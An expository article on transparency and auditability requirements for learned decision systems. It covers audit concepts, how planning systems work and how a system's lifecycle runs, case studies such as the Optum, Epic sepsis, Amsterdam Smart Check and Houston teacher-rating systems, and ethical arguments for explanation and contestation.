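# Transparency and auditability requirements for learned decision systems during development and after deployment

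## What learned decision systems are and what it means to audit one

A learned decision system is a program that learns its behaviour from data and makes or informs decisions. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, hospitals to rank patients by urgency, welfare agencies to sort claims, and car makers to steer vehicles. Because nobody wrote down the rule that the system follows, the people it affects, and often the people who run it, cannot easily tell how it reached a result. Transparency and auditability requirements are one response to this problem. They create duties to keep records, disclose information and let someone check the system, both during development and after deployment.

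Most of these duties fall on the developer, which builds the system, and the deployer, which uses it to make or inform decisions. A welfare agency that buys its software from a contractor is only a deployer, and it usually knows less about the product than the contractor. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a joint body of four British regulators, describes this gap in its 2022 discussion paper *Auditing algorithms*. Developers know more than deployers, who know more than regulators and the public. An audit is one way to narrow these gaps.

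### Rules written by hand and rules fitted to data

An agency that wants to sort claims for housing benefit could have a programmer write a rule that refuses any claim where monthly income exceeds 1,500 euros. Anyone who reads code can find that rule, ask who chose the number and predict how the program will treat a new claim. To build a learned system instead, a developer collects several thousand past claims with their outcomes and chooses a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure then adjusts the parameters in small steps until the outputs closely match the recorded outcomes. The resulting system can process new claims, but no line of its code gives the reason for a refusal.

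ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), an AI vocabulary from two international standards bodies, makes much the same distinction. It separates programs that manipulate symbols under explicitly defined rules from programs that implicitly encode information, which can come from experience or raw data. The second kind produces outputs with some probability of error, so an auditor of a learned system works largely with statistics. According to the DRCF paper, knowing the output in every circumstance would require testing every possible input.

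Some fitted systems are still easy to read. For example, a decision tree with a dozen branches can be learned entirely from data and fit on one page. Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* finds that a person can grasp a whole model only when it is relatively simple, whereas many trained models consist of millions of interdependent features. People also selected the past claims, decided which outcome to predict and set the score above which the agency refuses a claim. An auditor can question each of those choices even when no one can interpret the parameters.

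What happens to the output also matters. ISO/IEC separate prediction, decision and action. The same model can inform a caseworker's decision by supplying a score, or act by triggering an automatic refusal letter. The DRCF paper uses the term "decision architecture" for the whole arrangement around the model, including any human review, and recommends examining how far reviewers accept or question the system's recommendations. This is sensible, because a caseworker who has three minutes per claim and approves nearly every recommendation adds very little scrutiny, even if the decision is formally theirs.

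### Systems that plan

Many learned systems are one-step predictors. They take an input and return one output, such as a risk score, which someone can later compare with what happened. A planner picks a sequence of actions, and whether any one of them was good may become clear only after the others have followed. For example, a car that leaves the fast lane loses a few seconds at first and gains them back when it reaches its exit, so the lane change looks like a mistake if it is judged alone.

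Every system that acts repeatedly has a policy, the learned rule that maps what it observes to what it does next. A policy can be pure reflex. A learned planner is a learned system that chooses actions by forming and weighing possible sequences of future actions, whether or not its developer built in an explicit planning step. Many planners rely on a world model, a learned predictor of what will happen after a given action. Write s₁ for the present situation and a₁ for the first action. The world model predicts s₂ from s₁ and a₁, then s₃ from s₂ and a₂, and so on for H steps. Another function gives each step a value r, and the planner looks for the sequence with the largest total:

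r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H)

Five possible manoeuvres at each of eight steps give 5⁸, or 390,625, sequences, so a planner usually examines only the more promising ones. Prediction errors accumulate over the steps. A world model that predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets all eight right only about 66% of the time. Because the planner selects the plan with the highest predicted score, it can also choose an adversarial plan, which the world model predicts will succeed but which fails in practice.

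Different planner designs give an auditor very different material to examine. The most explicit design searches over a learned world model. DeepMind's MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and Atari video games, learns to predict the consequences of moves and then searches through a tree of possible continuations. An auditor can print the tree, but the situations in it are represented by lists of numbers with no fixed meaning.

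A network can also learn to plan without any search procedure in its code. The standard examples are networks that learned by trial and error to solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Any plan in these networks is a pattern of internal activity that researchers must look for.

An end-to-end driving planner turns sensor data, mostly camera images, into a path for the next few seconds. The path is easy to draw on a map, but there may be no record of the reasons for it or of the rejected paths.

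A language-model agent writes its plan in words, calls tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, reads the results and revises the plan. Such an agent is the easiest case for an auditor only if the written plan actually drives its actions.

Many planners also carry out only the first action in a planned sequence, then discard the rest and plan again. A log of their actions therefore leaves out almost everything about the plans behind them, a problem that doesn't arise in ordinary record-keeping for one-step predictors.

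### Transparency, explanation, traceability and auditability

Transparency means that people who need information about a system, how it was made and how it is used can get it. An explanation is an account of why a system gave a particular output. It is faithful if it identifies what actually produced the output, rather than only sounding plausible. Traceability means that a decision can be followed back to the inputs, model version, data and human choices behind it. Auditability means that a system and its records have the features that make an audit possible.

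Mittelstadt acknowledges that the field has no broadly agreed definitions, and uses "transparency" only for how people design, test and govern a system, and "interpretability" for how the model works. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, also count information about decision-making processes as transparency. The broader definition suits the study of audits better because an auditor may need both kinds of information.

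A system can have some of these properties and lack others, as an invented case shows. An agency refuses a woman's housing benefit after its model scores her claim as high-risk. The agency's web page describes the model, its training data and its error rates. The system is transparent to that extent, but she cannot learn from the page why her claim failed. When she asks, the agency sends her a letter that gives undeclared income as the reason. This explanation may be wrong. If the agency produces its letters with a simpler model that approximates the real one, a letter can cite income when a change of address caused the high score.

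Suppose a woman appeals eight months after an agency used a learned model to refuse her claim. The agency retrains the model every month and overwrites the old version, so nobody can rerun her claim or check the letter she received. The decision isn't traceable, and traceability is hard to add later because, as Mittelstadt points out, nobody can compute an explanation after the event without the right data. A more careful agency would have stored her form, the model version and the name of the caseworker who confirmed the refusal. With those records, its staff could reproduce the score exactly but still not know why the model produced it.

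A system can be auditable even if the public sees nothing of it. An agency might publish no description of its model and give no reasons for its decisions, but archive every model version and let an outside auditor submit test claims. The auditor might then establish that the model refuses disabled claimants twice as often as others in the same circumstances. Verma and colleagues treat auditability as a capacity that a system can have whether or not it is transparent or explainable, though they add that transparency and explainability both contribute to it. The woman with the refused claim would probably want all four properties, but a law that secures one of them does not automatically secure the rest.

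### The parts of an audit

An audit is a structured check of a system or organisation against criteria set beforehand. The idea comes from older fields. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) describe a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it meets the criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes audits from verification, evaluation and assessment. Verification confirms whether a particular claim is true, evaluation measures or analyses properties, and assessment is the general word for either or both. A benchmark score on its own is therefore an evaluation, and it becomes part of an audit when a qualified person compares it with criteria to give others assurance.

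Audits often cover too little of the system they assess. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) illustrates the problem with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had updated the control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked training in countering its errors, so a test of one component would have missed much of what went wrong. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which over 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system. Even among the 58 works they selected for looking beyond the model, one claimed to audit systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, but measured only the model's accuracy. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its security and how it makes safety decisions, because even a model that is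 never released to the public can cause harm.

An auditor needs criteria to judge what an inspection finds. For the benefit model, one criterion might be that error rates for disabled and other claimants differ by no more than two percentage points. According to ICAEW's *The five elements*, guidance from a British accountancy body, criteria should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Learned systems often lack agreed criteria of this quality, and the DRCF paper concludes that without commonly agreed standards an audit can offer advice but no assurance.

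ISO defines evidence as records, statements of fact and other information that is relevant to the criteria and verifiable. The DRCF paper distinguishes audits by the evidence they use. A governance audit reviews policies and documents. An empirical audit measures inputs and outputs, as the news organisation ProPublica did when it compared the COMPAS tool's predictions of reoffending with what defendants did over two years. A technical audit examines data, source code and methods. Empirical audits can reveal a problem without revealing its cause, so they often come first. The evidence an auditor can collect depends on their access, which ranges from submitting inputs and reading outputs to inspecting the model's internals and its developer's files.

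The auditor derives findings from the evidence, one for each criterion, and then draws a conclusion from the findings. A conclusion about a learned system goes out of date quickly. Developers retrain some models weekly or even daily, and the DRCF paper warns that earlier performance figures may then no longer hold. Drift, a change after deployment in the inputs, the users or the system itself, can also make earlier test results invalid. Brundage and colleagues propose that each conclusion include the assumptions it rests on and lapse automatically when one of them fails. A fixed expiry date would be simpler to administer, but a certificate could then remain valid for months after the model was retrained.

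### Who audits, and when

The auditor's role is the least settled part of an audit. Fewer than half of the works that Davis and colleagues reviewed use the word "auditor", and those that do seldom specify what position or qualifications an auditor should have. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of auditor. An internal auditor belongs to the organisation under audit. An external auditor is independent but works for that organisation under contract. A third-party auditor neither belongs to the organisation nor is paid by it, and may be a regulator, a journalist or a non-profit group.

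Readers of audit reports should check which definitions a report uses. ISO counts certification audits as third-party, so a certification firm hired by the developer is a third party under ISO's definition but an external auditor under Cen and Alur's. Cen and Alur's usage has the advantage of drawing attention to who pays the auditor.

Internal auditors can work on a product before its release and help to improve it, but Verma and colleagues note that outsiders do not find them credible, partly because organisations rarely publish the audit findings. External auditors have more credibility but often less access. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes a combination for US federal agencies: audit units inside each agency, outside checks by the Government Accountability Office and the Inspectors General, and central review of the systems with the highest impact.

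Audits can also be retrospective or prospective. A retrospective audit, in Cen and Alur's terms, evaluates past behaviour, whether at intervals, continuously or after a particular event. A prospective audit takes place before deployment, or tests the system on situations that have not yet arisen. The agency could run invented claims through its model before launch and examine a year of real refusals afterwards. Prospective audits of planners are harder, because the auditor needs a simulation or a trial that runs long enough for the consequences of a plan to appear.

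### From choice of purpose to retirement

ISO/IEC describe the life of an AI system from inception through design, testing, deployment and operation to retirement. A later standard from ISO/IEC (2023) has ten stages and treats data planning, acquisition and preparation separately. The list below merges and shortens the two sequences and gives the checks that can be made at each stage.

| Stage | What happens | Checks that can enter |
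|---|---|---|
| Choice of purpose | The deployer settles what the system should predict or do | Impact assessment; review of whether the use is lawful and needs a learned system |
| Data | The developer acquires, labels and prepares data | Inspection of sources, gaps and labels |
| Design and training | The developer picks a model and an objective, then trains | Code review; records of versions and choices; inspection of internals |
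| Testing before release | The developer tries the system on fresh cases or in simulation | Prospective audit, internal or external |
| Deployment | The deployer connects the system to staff, software and procedures | Audit of the whole decision process, including human review |
| Operation | The system informs or makes real decisions | Logs; monitoring for drift; retrospective audits; outside tests by regulators or journalists |
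| Revision | The developer retrains the system, or the deployer finds a new use for it | Repetition of earlier tests; renewal or withdrawal of old conclusions |
| Retirement | The deployer switches the system off | Check that records survive for appeals and investigations |

The later rows get more attention. Researchers at MIT used a language model to sort a collection of AI governance documents by stage, and found that the documents mention risks most often at deployment and operation rather than at data collection. Journalists and other outsiders without special access can usually begin auditing only at deployment, because they have nothing to test before then. The developer chose the data long before that, and if nobody recorded how, no later audit can fully reconstruct how the choice was made.

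The stages do not always come in order. *AI system lifecycle*, guidance from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, notes that problems found after deployment can mean revising the requirements. Some systems keep learning while in use, and *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2020) observes that training, testing and use overlap in these systems. An auditor of such a system has no finished version to approve before release, and has to test it repeatedly as it changes.

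## Practical reasons for being able to inspect a system

A hospital or welfare agency can learn a lot about a learned decision system by running it on cases with known outcomes and counting the errors, which requires only the system's outputs from the developer. Inspection goes further by examining the training data, the quantity the system predicts, the model itself or the records of its use. It takes time and money, and many developers resist it. Apart from duties to the people a system decides about, there are four practical reasons to insist on inspection. It can reveal errors that an average hides, show whether a system will work in new conditions, let buyers and regulators check a developer's claims, and let people learn from failures.

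### Errors that an average hides

American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. One of the most widely used gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) identifies it as an Optum product.

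Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile of the score. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The researchers simulated removing this gap by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until both groups were equally sick at the margin. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

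Race was not among the algorithm's inputs. The trouble lay in its label, the quantity that the developer had trained it to predict. The label was each patient's medical costs in the following year, and hospitals read the resulting score as a measure of need. A score R is calibrated across two groups for an outcome Y if patients with the same score have the same average outcome in both groups:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

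Black and White patients with the same score had roughly the same costs. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 a year on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, because they cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes for this cost gap, including barriers to getting care and lower trust in doctors. An auditor who compared the scores only with costs would have passed the algorithm.

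The researchers could explain the bias because they had data that outsiders seldom get: the insurance claims fed to the algorithm, its scores, the objective the developer had set, and each patient's later costs, diagnoses and laboratory results. Scores and medical records alone would have revealed the disparity, but knowing the objective let the researchers explain it and identify a possible repair. To test that repair, they trained three models in the same way, each on a different label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The models differed much less in how well they predicted.

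Human review corrected little of the bias. Doctors considered enrolling patients whose scores were above the 55th percentile, and 19.2% of those enrolled in the programme were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score band.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer then found the same bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Together they tried a label that combined health with cost, and the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. The new label was still experimental, but they hoped to use it in a later version of the product.

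### Whether a system will hold up in new conditions

Developers usually test a model on cases they held back from training. This shows how the model will do on similar cases, but using the model may change the conditions that produced those cases.

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015). The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

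A less accurate system in the same project learned rules that people could read, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If hospitals had used this rule to send such patients home, the patients would have lost the care that made them appear low-risk. Testing on records held back from training could not reveal the danger, because the patients in those records had received the same care.

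The team knew how to correct the way the neural networks treated asthma, but rejected the networks because nobody could tell what similar patterns they had learned. It chose logistic regression instead, in which a doctor can see the weight on asthma and change it.

A tester who sees only outputs could have caught the asthma error by entering the same patient twice, with and without asthma, but would have had to think of asthma first. Reading a model can suggest questions nobody had thought to ask. This happened when Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with data on 14,199 patients and a model built to be readable, which graphs each factor's contribution. The model had learned the asthma pattern again, and it also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower risk. The 1990s team had missed these last two patterns. According to *Intelligible Machine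 Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later conference abstract, the old neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too.

Some of this is conjecture, since no hospital used the neural network to decide whom to admit. Readability also has limits. Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicted hospital readmission, had more than 4,000 terms, and they examined its predictions for three patients instead of reading every term.

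Inspecting the pneumonia model also revealed which uses it suits, information that no accuracy figure provides. In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the model good for health insurers but in need of repair before it guides treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, whereas a doctor has to decide what care to give.

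### Checking a developer's claims

Buyers often have only the seller's word for how accurate a system is. Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems, sold a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Researchers at the University of Michigan checked the model in 2021 against nearly 40,000 stays at their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model missed two thirds of sepsis patients and raised alerts on 18% of all patients, as Healthcare IT News reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A patient who set off an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis.

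Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. To a large extent, then, the model was predicting that doctors would recognise sepsis, and doing so at about the time they did. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition of sepsis.

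The Michigan team exposed the gap by testing the model's scores against its own medical records, and needed no access to the model's internals. But hundreds of hospitals were already using the product by then. A buyer who had seen Epic's definition of sepsis before signing could have questioned the figure without collecting thousands of cases. A regulator also needs to see it to tell whether a claim is false, or accurate but based on the wrong definition.

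A model's performance can also vary between hospitals, so one external test does not show how well it will work elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests of Epic's first sepsis model. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

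Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites. False alarms remained common with the second version, and staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

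The choice of sepsis definition also still affects measured performance. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently in nine hospitals and scored it against three established definitions. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. A developer could honestly advertise any of these figures, so a buyer needs to know which definition was used.

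### Learning from failures

When an agency abandons a faulty system, others can avoid its mistakes only if someone can find out what went wrong. Aviation has accident records for this purpose, but welfare agencies often have very little. According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, Rotterdam admitted that it had never tested its welfare fraud model for bias against vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency CNAF had never audited its model for bias.

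Amsterdam was far more open about Smart Check, a model for deciding which benefit applications deserved investigation. The fullest account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 and chose a readable model with 15 inputs. It left out gender, nationality and age, and trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The city considered the model fair if it wrongly flagged people from different groups at similar rates.

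The first version of the model failed a bias test in May 2022 because it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The team then reweighted the training data so that non-Western applicants with errors in their applications counted for less and Western applicants with errors counted for more. In further tests, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often, and the city measured a 20% gain in accuracy over caseworkers. In 2023, the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications.

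| Who or what selected the cases | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals, women |
| First model, 2022 | Non-Dutch nationals, men |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Neither Dutch nor non-Dutch nationals |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Dutch nationals, women |

In the pilot, Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers did, though the city had hoped it would flag fewer. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed a closer look. The official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

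Journalists could reconstruct all this because the city had released its documents and several versions of the model in response to a public records request. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing data on real applicants, so the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only aggregate results, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The journalists confirmed the bias in the first model and also found a bias against applicants with children, which the city had not looked for. Lighthouse published its code and methods, so other cities can study the failure before trying the same correction.

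Openness also had some effect before the pilot. Benefit recipients and their advocates on the city's Participation Council saw the plans, and their comments led the city to remove age and several other variables. But openness did not make the model fair or useful. The team could read every part of it and still did not foresee that the bias would reverse on live applications, which became clear only when its outputs were tested.

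Disclosure also did not give the critics much power. In March 2022, the Participation Council asked the city to stop, arguing that the experiment was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, and told its elected council about the pilot only in the month it was due to start. After the pilot, the city returned the work to caseworkers, whose own bias it had measured but not corrected.

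Published information can also be out of date. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry on Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks the system as out of use but still contains claims from before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally and judges applications better than staff do. The pilot found the opposite, so anyone who relied on the register would be misled.

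### Whether careful validation could be enough

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues against requiring that learned decision systems be understandable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't certain why lithium steadies mood. They accept such treatments because studies show that they help. Medical theories about why treatments work have often been wrong, so a convincing explanation can be weaker evidence than a good trial. If the most accurate model is also the hardest to understand, insisting on one that doctors can understand may harm patients. On this view, regulators should demand careful validation for a specific use and worry less about how the model reaches its answers.

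In the pneumonia project, moving from an AUC of 0.86 to 0.77 means ranking more patients wrongly, and some of them could die at home because a readable model rated them as safe. London's argument also fits the evidence from Amsterdam, where a trial on live cases revealed what inspection of a readable model had missed.

Still, the comparison with drugs assumes a good test. A good drug trial assigns treatment at random and measures something that matters to patients, such as survival. The health-cost algorithm had passed a much weaker test. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, including this one, and judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs. Epic's validation also measured the wrong thing, since billing codes are a poor guide to who has sepsis. The pneumonia models were tested on the wrong population.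 The test patients had already received hospital care, but the models were meant to help decide who should get it.

These were partly failures of validation, as London could argue, and better validation is part of the remedy. But someone had to examine the labels and training data to discover that the tests were measuring the wrong thing. Reading the rule was also a much safer way to find the asthma error than a randomised trial of the uncorrected pneumonia model, which might have revealed it too, but only by sending people with asthma home to see what happened.

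The objection is much stronger against a demand to understand a model's internals. In the health-cost and sepsis cases, the crucial information was what the model predicted and whose data the developer had used, and nobody needed to interpret its parameters. Validation can reasonably replace that understanding when staff can observe the true outcome soon afterwards, in the place where they will use the system. Epic's second sepsis model comes close to meeting this condition. It combines many decision trees and is hard to read, but a hospital can test it on its own patients and count the cases it catches and the false alarms it raises. Even there, Wong and colleagues could count only the sepsis cases that clinicians eventually treated, and they did not measure whether the model saved lives.

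## Ethical reasons, and the objections to them

Suppose a welfare agency runs a learned decision system that has beaten its caseworkers in careful trials. If London's argument about medicine applies here, the agency has done enough. Many philosophers and lawyers disagree because they think an agency can wrong people by how it decides, even when it decides correctly. Some want people to be able to contest decisions that affect them, and others want people to know the rules they live under. A third group thinks those who hold power must show they hold it rightfully, and a fourth thinks someone must answer for any harm. These arguments lead to different duties, so a measure that satisfies one may do little for another.

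### Contesting a decision

In American law, due process means that the government may not take a person's liberty or property without a fair procedure. Property in this sense can include a welfare benefit or a secure public job. The agency must normally give notice of what it intends to do and why, and then hold a hearing where the person can answer. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argued that automation was emptying both protections of their value. The argument runs as follows:

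1. A public agency that takes something important from a person owes that person notice and a hearing.
2. Notice has little value if the person cannot use it to find a mistake, and a hearing has little value if the official in charge presumes that the computer is right.
3. Some automated systems keep no record of the facts and rules behind a decision, and hearing officers tend to believe that computers rarely err.
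4. Agencies that use such systems must therefore give usable reasons, keep an audit trail and change how they conduct hearings.

The benefit systems of Colorado and Texas had no such audit trail. Citron also found that programmers changed the substance of rules when they turned them into code, and so made policy without authority. Most of these systems ran on rules written by hand. The problem is worse with a learned system, since there may be no written rule to compare with the statute.

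Hearings alone cannot solve this, partly because of cost. To decide whether a person is due an extra safeguard, American courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the safeguard's likely value against the burden on the government. Citron points out that this test works badly for automated systems, because working out a system's logic has a high fixed cost while the benefits build up over many cases. Suppose an expert examination costs $60,000 and one claimant stands to lose $3,000. No hearing officer would order the examination. But if the same fault has affected 500 such claimants, $1.5 million is at stake. Citron therefore wants official quality control of the system to replace part of the contest between claimant and agency.

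### The Houston teachers

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers partly by how much their students' test scores grew compared with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated the ratings with a statistical model called EVAAS. It divided each teacher's score by the standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty:

index = EVAAS score / standard error

An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, but in three successive years 20.3%, 24.4% and 25.0% of them left. A teachers' union and nine teachers sued.

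The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), started from an older rule that a teacher facing dismissal must be told the cause in enough detail to show any error. SAS kept the code behind the teachers' scores secret even from the district. The district admitted that it never checked the scores and that teachers could not replicate them. The union's expert could not replicate them either, despite having far more access to the code than a teacher would get. Even when someone found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it, because that meant paying to run the whole analysis again and could change other teachers' scores.

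The ruling was narrower than many accounts suggest. The district had asked the court to decide the case in its favour without a trial. The court refused on the due process claim, finding that the evidence amply supported the teachers. It sided with the district on the teachers' other claims, that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching, that the system was too vague and that it denied them equal protection. The due process reasoning concerned only whether a score was correctly calculated, which the court treated as separate from whether it measured good teaching. A teacher could therefore win the right to check the calculation of a score that measured teaching poorly.

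The parties settled in October 2017, before the case went to trial (Education Week, 2017). The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on these scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

### Knowing the rules

People may need to know the rules long before a decision goes against them. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) begins with Josef K., who is arrested and executed in Kafka's *The Trial* without ever learning the charge. A less extreme example is Washington, D.C., which introduced a scoring model for teachers in 2009. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why.

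Vredenburgh's term for what these people lack is informed self-advocacy. It covers having a say in the rules, planning one's conduct around them and challenging mistakes. The case for a right to explanation has these steps:

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy wherever they are subject to a hierarchical institution that they cannot avoid.
2. Opaque decisions, whether by officials or by algorithms, threaten that interest.
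3. Explanations are necessary to protect it, and their cost is tolerable for everyone concerned.
4. When a constraint on decision-makers is necessary to protect a weighty interest, and its cost is tolerable, people have a right to it.
5. People therefore have a right to explanations from those who run such institutions.

The explanations are of two kinds. One states the rule and the main reasons for it, so that people can object to the rule or how it is used. The other describes what people generally have to do to get a result, such as which habits make borrowers likely to repay. Neither requires a full account of how a model processed one person's data. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, looked for supposed welfare overpayments using a fixed rule that spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months of seasonal work and nothing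 in the other six would appear to earn 1,000 dollars every fortnight, and so to have claimed too much while out of work. According to Vredenburgh, once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such errors without knowing anything more about their own debt notice.

A person who has evidence about a decision but not the reasons for it may be unable to contest it. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs that required personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm's father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint, but most applicants would not have known that the score gave them grounds for one. Vredenburgh therefore also wants institutions to provide free experts and advocates, who would help people in the way a caseworker can explain a benefit refusal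 and help to contest it.

Vredenburgh also uses free experts to help answer a problem about cost. A simple explanation may be too crude to use, but one tailored to each person may cost too much. An expert who sees many cases can work from general descriptions and notice patterns that no single applicant could. If even that fails, Vredenburgh holds that an institution that imposes serious harms or controls things to which people are entitled may not use a procedure so opaque that they cannot learn how to comply. If the institution distributes benefits such as jobs, a more abstract explanation may be enough, provided that all applicants are equally well placed to use it.

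Other philosophers doubt that there is such a right. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases an explanation is unnecessary, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to get what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare to support a right. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, also argues that the explanations people have reason to want may be impossible to get from automated systems.

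This criticism works better against some parts of informed self-advocacy than others. Discrimination is often easier to find in statistics than in the reasons for one refusal, as Vredenburgh accepts. American regulators check whether any group's hiring rate is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate, and an employer with such a gap then has to justify its procedure. But an audit cannot replace an explanation for someone trying to plan. A loan applicant who learns that a model treats men and women equally still doesn't know whether to pay off a credit card or save for a larger deposit.

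*What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) argues that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they judge, and that using an automated system sometimes violates these duties. If this is right, an agency could wrong a claimant by relying on scores it does not understand, even if the claimant never asks for a reason.

### Justifying power

In most of these arguments the person affected comes first. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues instead that decision-makers owe explanations primarily to the whole political community. Lazar is concerned with governing, which means setting, applying and enforcing the rules of an institution. Welfare agencies do this, and so do social media companies when they police speech. The argument has four steps:

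1. Power to govern others conflicts with their freedom, equality and collective self-government unless its holders follow proper procedures (legitimacy) and have a right to hold it (authority).
2. When the stakes are high, power meets these two standards only if the community that authorises it can tell that it does. Lazar calls this the publicity requirement.
3. The community can tell only if those in power can explain how they decide.
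4. Those who govern by means of computational systems must therefore be able to explain those systems to the community.

Lazar supports the second step with a hypothetical case. A town secretly picks 100 residents at random to be constables, who can fine people for littering, and keeps no record of its choices. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some litter. Nobody can confirm that the stranger is a constable, so Lazar doubts that the order gives you any reason to obey.

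Critics can resist this step by arguing that a government may have the right to rule even if ordinary citizens cannot tell that it does. The step is easier to defend for limits on power than for the right to rule, because citizens cannot hold officials to limits if they cannot tell when officials break them.

The resulting duty requires officials to be able to explain any decision when asked, in terms that a reasonably competent citizen can follow, but they need not explain every decision. Citizens should be able to learn which rules and data a system uses, whether it treats like cases alike and whether a trivial change in the input would reverse the result. It should also be possible to trace the authority for each decision back to the public. Lazar expressly does not require a technical account of a complex model's inner workings.

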